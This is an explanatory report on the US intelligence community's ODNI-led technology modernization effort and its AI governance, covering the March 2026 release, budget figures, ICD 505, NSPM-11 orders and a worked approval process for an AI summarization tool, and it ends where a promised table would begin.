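# The US intelligence community's technology modernization effort led by ODNI

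## What ODNI announced and when the effort began

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the country's 18 intelligence organizations, is leading a technology modernization effort to update their networks, security practices and software, and to set common rules for their use of AI. Work began in 2025, the first year of the second Trump administration, and ODNI published a short summary of first-year results on 26 March 2026. Some accounts date the start to August 2026 because a trade article that month presented the effort as newly launched. ODNI calls the effort the largest of its kind in history but did not say how much it costs.

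### The intelligence community and its director

The intelligence community (IC) is a group of organizations that Congress has defined in law. Only two are independent agencies, ODNI itself and the CIA. Nine belong to the Department of War, the name the administration has used for the Department of Defense since September 2025. These include the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects American ones, and the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs the spy satellites. The remaining seven are parts of other departments, such as the FBI's intelligence arm in the Justice Department. The newest member is the Space Force's intelligence element, which joined as the eighteenth in January 2021.

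Congress created ODNI after the attacks of 11 September 2001, through the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004. According to ODNI's *Open Government Plan* (2014), the office began operations on 21 April 2005, when John Negroponte took the oath as the first Director of National Intelligence (DNI). ODNI describes the DNI as the head of the intelligence community and the president's principal adviser on intelligence, but the law gives the DNI less authority than the word "head" implies. The director of the CIA reports to the DNI, but the director of the NSA answers to the Secretary of War, and the 2004 act protects the authority of department heads over their own agencies.

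Technology is one of the areas where the DNI has more authority. Under the National Security Act, the DNI sets common information technology standards for the whole community and an "enterprise architecture", a master plan for how the agencies' systems fit together. The DNI must also make the agencies comply with that architecture. The IC's chief information officer (IC CIO), the ODNI official responsible for shared technology policy, can approve or refuse technology purchases related to it. The DNI also has influence through the National Intelligence Program, the main intelligence budget, which the DNI puts together through a single planning and budgeting process. According to the Congressional Research Service (2025), that process has applied to all 18 components.

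The DNI can tell an agency which standard to follow, hold up a purchase and argue over next year's funds, but cannot carry out the work. The agencies own their networks, employ their own engineers and run their own projects, so an ODNI policy becomes a functioning system only when as many as 17 other organizations act on it. Issuing a standard is much easier than getting the agencies to follow it, so an announcement that ODNI has issued one does not mean the agencies now follow it.

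Intelligence computers also have their own security rules. US law treats a government system as a national security system if it handles classified information or if its use involves intelligence activities, codes and code-breaking, or the command of military forces or weapons. Routine office systems such as payroll generally do not count. The National Institute of Standards and Technology writes the security standards for ordinary federal systems, while the Committee on National Security Systems (CNSS), an interagency body that grew out of a 1990 presidential directive, sets the requirements for national security systems. An NSA engineer may therefore have to satisfy CNSS requirements, ODNI's policies for the intelligence community and the Department of War's own rules for the same machine. Several parts of the modernization effort are meant to keep these overlapping rules from multiplying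 the paperwork.

### The eight items in the March 2026 release

The main public document on the effort is ODNI's *DNI Gabbard Announces Largest-Ever Intelligence Community Cybersecurity Investment and Modernization Effort* (2026), a news release issued on 26 March under then director Tulsi Gabbard. It consists of a brief introduction and an unclassified summary in eight bullet points. ODNI reported the following points, given here in their original order and in plain language.

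1. ODNI targeted vulnerabilities and modernized networks and data centers, to make them more resistant to attack and improve their performance.
2. ODNI launched a shared repository of cybersecurity authorizations, the formal decisions by which officials accept the risk of running a system. The aim is to end duplicate assessments of the same hardware and software.
3. ODNI defined and rolled out a new zero trust strategy. Zero trust is a security design that checks every request for data instead of trusting whoever is already inside the network.
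4. ODNI expanded automated threat hunting, the search for intruders who have already got past the defenses, across the community's networks.
5. ODNI issued policies and standards to promote reciprocity, one agency's acceptance of another's security assessment, across IC and Department of War systems.
6. ODNI teamed up with the Department of War so that both could use the same classified data centers of commercial cloud providers, a step it credits with halving costs.
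7. Gabbard directed the National Counterintelligence and Security Center, which is part of ODNI, to act against foreign intelligence services that seek to mount cyberattacks on US interests.
8. ODNI is developing the policy framework, governance and standards to speed up AI adoption "for cybersecurity and other critical technology".

The first seven items are in the past tense, but the eighth, on AI, is in the present because ODNI had not finished the framework. Early press coverage blurred this distinction. CyberScoop's *ODNI tackles AI, threat hunting, app cybersecurity in year-one tech review* opened with the claim that the effort had already led to policy standards for AI in cyber defense, and only further down quoted ODNI's wording, in which those standards were still to come.

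The AI item is also narrower than it first appears. It covers AI for cybersecurity and "other critical technology", a phrase that could include many things, but ODNI did not mention analysts using language models to read reports, rules for buying models from commercial companies, or how to test them. Broader instructions on AI came later from the president in NSPM-11, the 5 June 2026 memorandum on AI in national security agencies.

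Even the past-tense items are hard to assess. ODNI did not say how many networks it modernized or out of how many, which agencies contribute to the repository, how many authorizations the repository holds, or how much faster the threat hunting is. It gave no baselines and named no agencies other than itself and the Department of War. The only figures in the eight items are ODNI's own claims about cloud costs. Some of these omissions are legitimate, since a list of networks with new defenses would also show which networks lack them. But a count of shared authorizations seems unlikely to help an adversary much.

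Reporters at the time could add little from outside ODNI. Defense One's *ODNI is building a framework to boost spy agencies’ AI adoption* drew on an unnamed ODNI official who spoke under ground rules that accompanied the release, and CyberScoop worked from the summary. Their articles are good evidence that ODNI made these claims in March 2026 and of how it wanted them read, but they do not independently confirm them.

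### When the effort began

The effort appears to have begun in 2025. ODNI presented the March release as "year-one results" of work "over the past year", and Defense One reported that the Trump administration had launched the effort "last year". CyberScoop described a year-long effort that began before the national cyber strategy, which the White House released shortly before the March announcement.

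ODNI described the effort as carried out in support of that strategy, but the work started in 2025 and the strategy appeared in 2026, so the work cannot have started in order to carry it out. It is safer to say, as CyberScoop does, that the ODNI initiatives reflect many of the strategy's goals.

ODNI did not cite a founding order, a start date or a charter for the effort, and there may never have been one. CyberScoop described the release as a summary of cyber and technology work in the first year under Gabbard, who took office in February 2025. On that reading, "year one" is her first year as director, and the effort is the name ODNI gave afterwards to the technology work it did in that time. That would make it harder to separate the effort from work that was going to happen anyway, and therefore harder to check any claim that its size is a record.

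CyberScoop also called the release ODNI's first significant cybersecurity announcement under Gabbard. The effort had thus run for about a year before any public account of it, which helps explain why people later got the date wrong.

### How August 2026 became a launch date

The August date comes from *Inside ODNI's Push to Modernize IC Technology* (Host, 2026), published on 17 August 2026 by ExecutiveGov, a news site for companies that sell to the federal government. Host wrote that ODNI "has launched" its largest-ever community-wide technology modernization effort, and told contractors in cybersecurity, cloud and AI that they stood to benefit.

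Judging by its website, ODNI did not launch anything in August. On 18 August, the day after the article, the newest press release listed in ODNI's *Newsroom* was about the swearing-in of Jay Clayton as DNI. *Jay Clayton Sworn In As Director Of National Intelligence* (2026) dates that event to 3 August and does not mention a technology programme. By early September ODNI had added one more August item to its home page, remarks that Aaron Lukas, the principal deputy director, gave on 12 August at DoDIIS, a conference on defense intelligence information systems. The speech could have contained news, but ODNI did not post it as a programme announcement and Host did not cite it.

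The ExecutiveGov article gives the correct date under its first numbered heading, where Host wrote that the cyber and IT modernization effort began when the new administration came into office in 2025. The article's opening and photo caption describe a launch, so readers who saw only those thought the effort began in August.

Host listed five efforts, all with earlier origins: groundwork for AI adoption, more work with quantum computing, the repository of cybersecurity authorizations, new AI research projects, and a change in who oversees In-Q-Tel, a CIA-backed venture capital firm that invests in technology useful to spies.

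| Item in the August article | Where the news came from | When it first appeared |
|---|---|---|
| AI policy framework | ODNI's March release, by way of Defense One | March 2026 |
| Quantum computing | ODNI's annual threat assessment | 18 March 2026 |
| Repository of authorizations | ODNI's March release, by way of CyberScoop | 26 March 2026 |
| Five AI research projects | ODNI's research agency, IARPA | 7 January 2026 |
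| Oversight of In-Q-Tel | Politico | March 2026, as a plan |

The research projects are the oldest item announced. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Agency (IARPA), which funds high-risk research for the intelligence agencies, introduced them at an event for prospective bidders in Rockville, Maryland, as IARPA (2026) reported later that month. More than 550 people had registered. Defense One reported in March that Gabbard was seeking to bring In-Q-Tel under ODNI's management, over objections from the CIA and others. By August, Host, again citing Politico, described a strategy that ODNI had finalized.

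Only two of Host's five headings, the AI framework and the repository, match items in the March release. Host puts a third March item, the order to the counterintelligence center, under the repository heading, where it does not really belong. The introduction mentions zero trust. Host's list omits the modernized networks, the automated threat hunting, the reciprocity policies and the cloud partnership with the Department of War, although the partnership would probably interest cloud contractors.

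The March release does not mention quantum computing, IARPA or In-Q-Tel. Host, a trade journalist, grouped them under the modernization effort, which ODNI had not done in its summary. The grouping is reasonable for a trade journalist, since all three involve ODNI and technology and readers want to know where the money is going.

Host's statement that ODNI "is prioritizing" quantum work needs the most care. It rests on the threat assessment that ODNI published through *DNI Gabbard Releases 2026 Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026). In the assessment, ODNI warned that a cryptographically relevant quantum computer would endanger financial, medical and government data. Such a machine would be large and reliable enough to break the public-key encryption now in wide use, and ODNI said that no country had yet built one. A threat assessment describes dangers, so this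 warning does not show that ODNI has a quantum programme or that the March effort includes one.

Host's AI section, which is based on the March reporting, also omits NSPM-11, a memorandum that gave national security agencies new instructions on AI. The president had signed it ten weeks before the August article appeared. A reader relying on the article would get the date of the effort wrong and miss the most important AI development of that summer.

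### Largest by what measure?

ODNI called the effort the largest three times in its March release, with a different scope each time: the largest cybersecurity investment and modernization effort in the title, the largest technology and cybersecurity effort in the first paragraph, and the largest technology investment and modernization effort "in history" in Gabbard's quotation. Host's version dropped both "investment" and "cybersecurity", which makes it a fourth claim. Any recent year could plausibly have set a record for cybersecurity spending, because there is now much more cybersecurity to buy. A record for spending on all technology is a bigger claim, because the spending would have to exceed that of every earlier programme of networks, data centers and clouds.

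A claim of this kind needs an amount, a boundary around what counts, and something to compare it with. ODNI supplied none of them.

An outsider could not work out the amount from public budgets. Since 2007 the DNI has had to disclose the total that Congress appropriates to the National Intelligence Program within 30 days of the end of each fiscal year. According to ODNI's budget page, this requirement follows a recommendation of the 9/11 Commission, and a later law extended it to the size of the yearly budget request. ODNI's *DNI Releases FY 2027 Budget Request Figure for the National Intelligence Program* (2026) rules out any further disclosure except for the few unclassified appropriations, so the public has no figure for technology, cybersecurity or any single agency's share.

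The totals below come from that notice, from ODNI's *DNI Releases FY 2026 Budget Request Figure for the National Intelligence Program* (2025) and *DNI Releases Appropriated Budget Figure For 2025 National Intelligence Program* (2025), and from ExecutiveGov's *ODNI, DOD Disclose FY24 Appropriated Budget for Intel Programs*. The source for the oldest is ODNI (2013).

| Fiscal year | National Intelligence Program | Status |
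|---|---|---|
| 2013 | $52.7 billion, then $49.0 billion after automatic cuts | Appropriated |
| 2023 | $71.7 billion | Appropriated |
| 2024 | $76.5 billion | Appropriated |
| 2025 | $73.3 billion | Appropriated |
| 2026 | $81.9 billion | Requested |
| 2027 | $81.9 billion | Requested |

These figures don't show whether the technology investment was a record. The total for fiscal 2025, when the effort began, was $3.2 billion lower than the year before. The administration then requested about 12 percent more for fiscal 2026 and exactly the same amount for 2027. Congress may appropriate a different amount than requested, and technology spending can rise while the total falls, or the reverse. Year-to-year changes this large could hide an effort costing several billion dollars.

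Inflation makes a spending record easier to set. The 2025 appropriation was 39 percent above the original 2013 figure, and US consumer prices rose by about the same proportion over those years. An agency that spends the same share of its budget on computers as it did in 2013 will report far more dollars now. If "largest-ever" means the most dollars, unadjusted for inflation, the claim may well be true, but it would not be very informative.

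Some of the effort's funding may be outside the National Intelligence Program, because the effort includes joint projects with the Department of War, which has a separate budget for military intelligence. The department's *Fiscal Year 2027 Military Intelligence Program Budget Request* totals $50.0 billion, again with no breakdown. Congress has more information than the public but cannot share it. *Senate Report 119-51*, the Senate Intelligence Committee's report on the fiscal 2026 intelligence bill, has a classified annex, and the committee wrote in the public part that classification prevents anyone, including the committee, from disclosing budget details.

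### Earlier programmes on the same scale

Without an amount, the effort can be compared with others only by scope, and others were also broad. Defense One described the current push as part of a longer modernization that has spanned multiple administrations and sped up over the past decade with the move to the cloud.

James Clapper, DNI from 2010 to 2017, started the first big shared programme of that period, the Intelligence Community Information Technology Enterprise, in the early 2010s. Until then, the agencies had mostly built and bought their own systems. Clapper planned to give them a common desktop, shared clouds and a shared store of applications, so that an analyst in one agency could find and use what another had. His plan was at least as ambitious as anything in the March release.

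The intelligence community's commercial cloud came through a CIA contract called C2S, under which Amazon Web Services built and ran cloud infrastructure for the agencies. Press reports in 2013 valued the contract at $600 million. Its successor, C2E, has five large vendors. In 2019, while planning C2E, the CIA told industry that it could be worth tens of billions of dollars over its life. If the final figure is close to that, C2E alone could rival ODNI's effort as the largest. However, ODNI may be counting current C2E spending as part of its own effort, and it has not published what the effort includes.

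The closest comparison is the technology roadmap for the whole community that ODNI (2024) released on 30 May 2024. It was the first of its kind, and ODNI promised to update it every year. More than 100 technical leaders had worked on the recommendations, and all 18 organizations endorsed them. The roadmap has five focus areas and 19 initiatives, according to Federal News Network's *Intelligence community pushes for ‘AI at scale’ under new IT roadmap*. Adele Merritt, then the IC CIO, told the outlet that agencies could not pick and choose among them: "It is a collection of things that all must be done."

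Much of the March 2026 list had precedents in that roadmap. It included a cybersecurity focus area and called for zero trust to reach "basic" maturity by 30 September 2025 and "intermediate" maturity two years later. A steering committee with members from all 18 organizations was already meeting. The roadmap also called for better use of the multi-vendor cloud, and by the time Merritt spoke, four of the five vendors had permission to operate on the community's classified networks. Other plans in the roadmap were absent from the March release. Quantum-resistant encryption was to reach IC networks by fiscal 2027, and the agencies were to get a shared repository of AI models and training data between fiscal 2026 and 2029.

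ODNI could fairly answer that the 2024 roadmap was a plan, while the March release reports things it has done. If the 2025 effort funded what the roadmap only proposed, it could be larger than its predecessor in actual spending, which is the comparison that matters. Merritt had asked for "bold and transformational investments", and the agencies may then have received them.

On AI, though, the timeline is evidence against the claim of unprecedented speed. Under the roadmap, officials were to develop community-wide AI guidance, including standards and use policies, by fiscal 2025, which ended on 30 September 2025. ODNI was still developing its framework and standards for AI in cybersecurity when it issued the March release almost six months later. The guidance and the framework may be separate documents, and the administration changed in between. Even so, the new effort was continuing unfinished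 work on AI guidance, on a schedule the previous effort had already set.

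## The rules ODNI must write for using AI

ODNI was still working on its AI framework when it published the March 2026 results, but the agencies already had AI ethics principles from 2020 and a binding AI directive from January 2025. In June 2026 the president ordered ODNI and other offices to write many more rules, most of them by early October. It is mostly unclear from outside the government how much of that work they have finished.

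### How a rule reaches an analyst's desk

An AI rule typically goes through five stages before it changes what an analyst can do. First, the president sets the aim and assigns the work in a memorandum. CNSS, for national security systems, or the DNI, for the intelligence community, then turns that aim into a policy that binds the agencies. Technical standards then set the exact requirements. Each agency writes its own policy to suit its mission and legal authorities. Finally, an agency official approves a particular tool for a particular use, and the analyst can start using it.

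The DNI's binding policies are called Intelligence Community Directives (ICDs), and the more detailed documents under them include Intelligence Community Standards. In December 2024, ODNI used one such standard to set out how agencies and their analysts must cite open-source and commercial information, including services powered by AI, according to Federal News Network. MeriTalk reported that the standard also covers generative AI tools.

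Whether or not a president asks for such rules, a law that Congress passed with the intelligence authorization act for fiscal 2023 requires the DNI to create and update policies on how the agencies buy, build, use and share AI. PolicyRisk's *Additional Responsibilities of Director of National Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Policies* summarizes the duty.

### The rules in force before 2026

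The oldest community-wide rules are the ethics principles of 2020. ODNI's *Principles of Artificial Intelligence Ethics for the Intelligence Community* describes them as a guide to whether and how to develop and use AI. There are six, which MeriTalk listed at the time:

- respect the law and act with integrity
- be transparent and accountable
- be objective and equitable
- keep development and use centered on people
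- be secure and resilient
- draw on science and technology

ODNI said the principles do not override any law, executive order or policy. A companion framework helps staff apply the principles when they buy, design or manage an AI system.

Later documents made these general principles harder to ignore. The 2023 law requires the DNI's AI policies to follow ODNI's ethics guidance, and the 2025 directive lists the principles and the framework among the minimum safeguards for every agency's AI.

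In November 2024 ODNI also disclosed interim guidance on acquiring and using foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as chatbots. According to DataGuidance's *ODNI discloses Intelligence Community Guidance on Acquisition and Use*, ODNI noted in the guidance that agencies may collect, keep and share information about Americans for approved purposes under Executive Order 12333, the main presidential order on intelligence activities. This matters for foundation models because any model trained on internet text has almost certainly absorbed information about Americans.

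The most important of the earlier rules is ODNI's *ICD 505 Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The Washington Times (2024) reported in May that ODNI was preparing its first directive on AI, which would set minimum standards for all 18 agencies. In August, John Beieler, the community's AI chief, told the newspaper that the rules were meant to last regardless of who was in charge. Avril Haines, then the DNI, signed the directive on 17 January 2025, three days before the administration changed.

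ICD 505 requires every agency to appoint a chief AI officer. These officers sit on a council under a chief AI officer for the whole community, who is accountable for carrying out the directive. Agencies must test and audit their AI periodically, give staff a way to report misuse, and list each model in a central registry. People who use an AI system remain responsible for the resulting analysis and decisions.

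Beieler's prediction has mostly held so far. Under the new administration, ODNI made what it called technical amendments to ICD 505, *Artificial Intelligence*, which removed the role that the original version gave the community's diversity chief. The amended directive kept the ban on unlawful discriminatory bias and a reference to Executive Order 14110, President Biden's main order on AI, which President Trump had revoked on 20 January 2025. ODNI's website still listed ICD 505 among its directives in July 2026.

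### What ODNI was developing in March 2026

ICD 505 makes the March announcement harder to interpret. ODNI wanted its new framework, governance and standards to speed up adoption and make systems work together across the agencies. But ICD 505 had already set up a governance structure and made the community's chief AI officer responsible for getting the agencies' AI to work together. ODNI did not mention the directive or explain how the new framework related to it.

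One possibility is that ODNI was writing a replacement. Another, which seems more likely, is that it was still filling in the old directive. Haines's text called for at least eight further documents or systems, including:

- a risk management framework for AI
- the central model registry
- guidance on models whose training data may include information about Americans
- guidance on using AI to analyze such information
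- standards for documenting training data
- guidelines for judging whether a model could leak classified material
- procedures for warning other agencies about risks in contractors' AI
- a set of AI skills for different jobs

Several of these rules could fairly be described as part of a policy framework, governance and standards. If the March item refers to them, it describes the second half of work that began under the previous administration.

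In August 2026 Host still described the framework as unfinished, but only on the strength of the March reporting.

### NSPM-11 and its four pillars

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) made the task much larger. ODNI's March item had centered on cybersecurity, but the memorandum covers AI across the "national security enterprise", which means the Department of War, the intelligence community and any other agency with a national security role. It also set deadlines, which ODNI had not done. These run from the memorandum's date, which the Office of the Federal Register's *National Security Presidential Memorandum on Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (2026) gives as 5 June, so orders with 90 days were due on 3 September and those with 120 days on 3 October.

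The first of the policy's four pillars is adoption. Agencies must find missions where AI would help, remove unnecessary barriers, and make the most advanced frontier models broadly available to national security staff "without delay".

The rules on adaptation cover where agencies get their AI. Agencies should start from commercial or open-source AI and use a range of suppliers. If security or the mission rules out a commercial product, they may customize AI or build their own, and should share the result with other agencies where possible.

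Under the assurance pillar, agencies must make sure that their AI is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. The White House defines a reliable system as one that performs as required under given conditions, and a robust system as one that keeps performing when conditions change, including to ones its designers did not intend. It defines steerability as the ability to shape a system's internal behavior toward given objectives, and controllability as the ability to monitor and correct a system. The pillar also requires agencies to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can switch off or secretly alter an AI system on which the military depends.

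The accountability pillar bars agencies from using AI to censor speech, embed ideological bias or conduct "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance". It leaves commanders and agency heads responsible for compliance. The surveillance clause adds little to existing law. The clause on ideological bias is newer, but the White House did not define the term, so whoever writes the detailed policy will have to define it.

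The first and third pillars conflict because testing a new model properly takes time, and an agency that waits for the results cannot make the model available without delay. The White House did not say which pillar takes priority, so the officials who write policies under the memorandum will have to decide, probably tool by tool. In a commentary for the Council on Foreign Relations, Michael C. Horowitz, a former defense official who worked on emerging capabilities, described the memorandum as "all about trust". Another contributor argued that the time for debating AI governance in the abstract is over and that the task now is to make it work.

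NSPM-11 also rescinded NSM-25, President Biden's October 2024 memorandum on AI in national security, along with "associated guidance". ICD 505 can stand without NSM-25 because its legal authority comes from statutes and Executive Order 12333. But it requires agencies to carry out impact assessments consistent with NSM-25 and requires the community's risk framework to incorporate NSM-25's restrictions on use, so an agency that follows ICD 505 to the letter is applying rules that the president has withdrawn.

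The White House requires agency heads to update all their AI policies to match the new guidance once it is out, and then to review them every year. The first update has no fixed date, so a delay in the new guidance also delays corrections to the old directive.

### Orders and deadlines

The table covers the classified annex and the orders that give the DNI or the heads of intelligence agencies a role. All dates are in 2026. "Unconfirmed" means completion is neither established nor ruled out.

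| Order | Responsible officials | Due | Known status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI governance policy for national security systems | CNSS and the director of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), after consulting intelligence agencies | 3 September | No published policy known |
| Classified annex | None named | 3 September | Unconfirmed |
| Roadmap for computing resources | The president's science adviser and the OMB director, with the DNI and others | 3 September | Unconfirmed |
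| Faster purchasing of advanced AI models | Secretary of War, DNI, heads of agencies with intelligence elements | 3 October | Unconfirmed |
| Partnerships to help companies secure their AI | Secretaries of War and Energy, DNI, NSA director | 3 October | Unconfirmed |
| Exchanges of data and models | DNI, Secretaries of War and Energy, NSA director | 3 October | Start unconfirmed |
| Reserve of outside AI experts | Director of the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), with the Secretary of Homeland Security, after consulting the DNI | 3 October | Start unconfirmed |
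| Training curriculum | DNI and Secretary of War | 3 October | Unconfirmed |
| AI risk strategy and baseline security practices | DNI, Secretary of War, NSA director | 3 October | Unconfirmed; White House review comes before publication |
| Standard testing methods | Secretary of War through the NSA director, and the DNI | 3 October | Unconfirmed; publication only "where appropriate" |
| Ending contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy | DNI for intelligence systems, other officials for theirs | None | Continuing duty |
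| Updating agency AI policies | Agency heads | After the new guidance, then yearly | Depends on the September items |
| Intelligence on foreign AI | DNI, with the intelligence agencies | None | Continuing duty |

The memorandum sets no deadline for the contract terminations, although Small Wars Journal (2026) listed them among the 90-day orders. The only time limits in the termination order concern waivers. A waiver can last at most a year, and an agency head must report it to the White House within 30 days.

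The DNI leads none of the orders due in September and shares the lead on every October order except the reserve. Jay Clayton, the new DNI, had been in office only two months when those fell due. Shared leadership could cause delays, since the DNI cannot finish the curriculum, for example, without the Secretary of War.

The lack of public news about these orders is weak evidence that officials missed the deadlines. The White House mentioned publication only for the risk strategy and the testing methods, and it could withhold both. Some of the orders are also easy to satisfy. Officials had to "initiate" the exchanges by October, and only to "initiate efforts to establish" the reserve. A first planning meeting might be enough. The White House required more for the curriculum, which the DNI and the Secretary of War had to "develop and implement".

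### The governance policy and its classified annex

The AI governance policy for national security systems is probably the most important item on the list, because agencies' own policies have to follow it. CNSS and the OMB director must specify how agencies should govern their use of AI in these systems, how they should carry out the policy, and what they must report.

The policy should match the rules for ordinary government systems as far as appropriate. The White House pointed to M-25-21, an April 2025 OMB memorandum on AI outside national security systems. It requires agencies to appoint chief AI officers, keep inventories of how they use AI, and apply minimum safeguards to "high-impact" uses, which seriously affect people's rights or safety. Intelligence agencies could adopt the first two fairly easily, since ICD 505 already requires chief AI officers and some inventories. The safeguards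 are harder to adopt. For example, M-25-21 provides for appeals of decisions affected by AI, but people under secret surveillance cannot appeal decisions they don't know about.

CNSS is a slightly odd choice to write the AI policy, because it has traditionally dealt with the security of systems, such as which encryption they use, and deciding what an agency may use AI for is a broader question. The committee was also being reorganized. Edwards (2026), in *Trump Releases National Security Systems Cybersecurity Policy*, reported that NSPM-12, the presidential memorandum of 12 June on the cybersecurity of national security systems, re-established CNSS and named the NSA director as national manager for those systems. The president issued it a week after NSPM-11 gave CNSS 90 days to write the AI policy.

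No published version of the policy was known by early December, three months after it was due. CNSS restricts some of its policies to government users, so the agencies may already have this one. Either way, people outside government cannot read the central rule on AI in these systems.

The annex will not be public. This is normal practice, as NSM-25 also had a classified annex. The White House wrote that the new annex would appear within 90 days "to address sensitive national security issues", but did not name an official to write it. The annex could add exceptions or restrictions to any of the four pillars, which limits what anyone can conclude from the public text. The public memorandum defines "AI incident response" but does not use the term anywhere else. The annex might use it, or the definition might be left over from an earlier draft.

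### Exchanges of data and models

The DNI, the Secretaries of War and Energy, and the NSA director must start joint exchanges of AI data and models for missions that several agencies share. These exchanges could save the agencies a lot of duplicated work. For example, if the NSA has trained a good translation model, the FBI should be able to use it instead of building another.

ODNI had already planned a shared repository in its 2024 roadmap. NSPM-11 added the Departments of War and Energy and required the exchanges to start by 3 October 2026 and be "accessible across multiple enclaves". An enclave is an isolated part of a network with its own security level and list of permitted users.

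That last requirement is the hardest, because a model can memorize parts of its training data and repeat them later. To address this, ICD 505 requires each agency's chief AI officer to decide whether a model has "reasonable potential to reveal or recreate" classified data it has been exposed to. If so, its output normally carries the highest classification and the tightest handling restrictions of any data it has been exposed to. The model must also run on systems approved for that data.

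Suppose the NSA trained its translation model on Top Secret intercepts, and an FBI analyst wants to use it on a Secret network to translate a public broadcast. If the NSA's officer decides that the model could reproduce the intercepts, the analyst can't use it there, even though the broadcast is public. The agencies could offer models trained only on low-classification data and copy them to more highly classified networks, but those models would lack the training that made the NSA's version valuable. They could also keep separate exchanges at each classification level, which is easier but does less to connect the enclaves.

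Differences between agencies also complicate data sharing. Under ODNI's data management directive, *ICD 504*, each agency has its own chief data officer, and one at ODNI sets the overall direction. Each agency also has its own rules for handling information about Americans, which the attorney general approves. A dataset that one agency may lawfully hold could be off limits to another, so an exchange has to check both who is asking and what they are cleared to see.

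ICD 505's model registry would help, but it is only an inventory where an agency can find out that a model exists. The exchange is supposed to let the agency use the model.

### The training curriculum and the expert reserve

The DNI and the Secretary of War share responsibility for an "AI for National Security Curriculum," which they must coordinate with existing government training on AI and cybersecurity. The curriculum is meant to teach staff to use AI systems in line with the rules and to keep them up to date on what the most advanced AI can and cannot do.

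Trainers can't teach the rules until the governance policy is ready. The policy was due only a month before the curriculum, so they had very little time to turn it into lessons, and less if it was late. Lessons on AI's limits need constant updating because new frontier models appear every few months, and a course that was accurate in June could be wrong by October. An analyst who learned that AI is bad at some task may avoid using it for that task for years, even after newer models improve at it.

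The White House also didn't specify who the curriculum is for beyond "relevant personnel", which could mean everyone who uses an AI tool or only specialists. Nor did it say whether staff must finish the training before they get access. ICD 505 had already told ODNI to work out which AI skills different jobs require, and that work should provide a starting point for the curriculum.

The OPM director, who oversees the federal civilian workforce, must work with the Secretary of Homeland Security to begin creating an "AI National Security Strategic Reserve" of experts outside the government who could help when needed. They must consult the DNI and other officials.

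Many of the best candidates work for companies that sell AI to the government or compete with those that do, so someone from one AI company could end up advising an agency on a rival's model. Most of the useful work would also require a security clearance, which can take months to get. If vetting started only after an emergency began, the reserve would arrive too late. The White House did not address pay, clearances or conflicts of interest in the public memorandum.

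OPM also runs a separate program, Tech Force, which is easy to confuse with the reserve. *Kupor teases department-specific Tech Force tracks* (Robles, 2026) reported in November that the two-year program had brought in about 500 engineers across agencies. These engineers may well help with the government's shortage of technical staff, but they don't count as progress on a reserve of outsiders.

### Intelligence on foreign AI

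One order in NSPM-11 requires the DNI to give priority to collecting and analyzing intelligence on foreign AI that threatens US security, the US economy or US competitiveness. This order has little to do with how the agencies use AI themselves, and it is the only one in NSPM-11 that the DNI leads alone.

The order covers the whole "AI technology stack", which the White House defined to include chips, servers, cloud services, data, models, their security and the applications built on them. It also covers how other countries use and regulate AI. Read literally, the order could extend to an ally's AI law if officials thought the law threatened American competitiveness, because the White House did not limit it to rivals such as China. But the Secretary of State must also plan how to share the findings with allies, which suggests that the White House mainly had adversaries in mind.

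The DNI would normally carry out an order like this through the National Intelligence Priorities Framework, a classified ranking of topics that guides what the agencies collect. Moving foreign AI up that ranking would be a real change, but outsiders would have almost no way to see it.

The DNI's role in AI policy has since grown beyond NSPM-11. DiMolfetta (2026), in *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*, reported on 5 October that Clayton was taking over the White House's AI portfolio. Clayton will lead a new task force that has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI. If the count began that day, the report would be due in early February 2027. The new role could give the DNI more influence with other departments on the unfinished orders, but it also adds a large job to Clayton's existing responsibility for many of those orders.

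### What a new summarization tool would have to pass

Suppose the Defense Intelligence Agency wants a tool that reads the night's reports on one country and drafts a one-page summary for its analysts. Under ICD 505, as it stood in July 2026, the process would go roughly as follows.

1. The agency checks whether the directive applies. Most of it does not cover an unmodified AI tool that anyone can use free of charge on the same terms. It also does not cover a trial to decide whether to buy, as long as nobody uses the results in real operations. A summarizer for daily use on a classified network is covered.
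2. An official decides whether to grant the tool a security authorization to operate. The agency's chief AI officer joins the process when necessary to make sure that it complies with the directive.
3. The agency decides whether the AI is appropriate for this particular use. A tool that is good enough to summarize news reports may not be good enough to summarize reports from human sources, where one lost "allegedly" can change the meaning.
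4. The agency assesses the risks, including those to privacy and civil liberties. It can waive a minimum safeguard, but must normally report the waiver to the community's chief AI officer within three days. That officer passes it on to ODNI's civil liberties and privacy officer.
5. The agency's chief AI officer decides whether the tool could reveal classified data it has been exposed to. If the developers trained it on a Top Secret archive, its summary of ten Secret reports may come out as Top Secret by default. If they did not, and the tool keeps nothing between sessions, the summary would probably get the same classification as one a person had written.
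6. The agency registers the model and tells users how to report errors and concerns. Analysts must be able to challenge or reject what the tool produces.
7. When the agency sends a summary to others, it tells them that AI produced it, for example with a watermark, unless security or operational reasons prevent this. The system should keep the link to the original reports as far as practicable, so that a reader can check a surprising sentence.
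8. The agency goes on testing the tool for unexpected changes in performance and audits it periodically. If a planned change could seriously disrupt another agency's work, it must give at least 30 days' notice.

Step 5 gives developers a strong reason to choose a tool that looks up reports as needed over one trained on the archive. The trained tool might write better summaries, but many of the intended readers would lack the clearance to see them.

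NSPM-11 leaves most of these steps unchanged but makes the fourth uncertain, because the risk framework and the impact assessment both refer to the rescinded NSM-25. Until new guidance arrives, the agency could keep using the old method, which is the cautious choice, or treat the old requirements as no longer in force and move faster. The CNSS policy should clarify whether they still apply, and will probably add other requirements.

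ICD 505 also sets no time limit on steps 2 to 5, so an agency can take as long as it likes to approve a tool. It does set deadlines for reporting a waiver and for warning of a change. The directive doesn't require an agency to accept another agency's decision on the same summarizer, so in the worst case all 18 agencies could review it separately while following the rules.

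## How AI systems are to be tested and limited

In NSPM-11, the president ordered national security agencies to make sure their AI is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, but did not set a passing score for any of these qualities. ODNI, the Department of War and the NSA have to develop tests for all four. The president also withdrew a 2024 list of AI uses that agencies had to avoid or treat with extra care, and experts disagree about how much protection this removed.

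### The four required qualities

The table applies the White House definitions to an agency's hypothetical model that reads incoming reports overnight and flags any about smuggled missile parts, so that an analyst can read those first.

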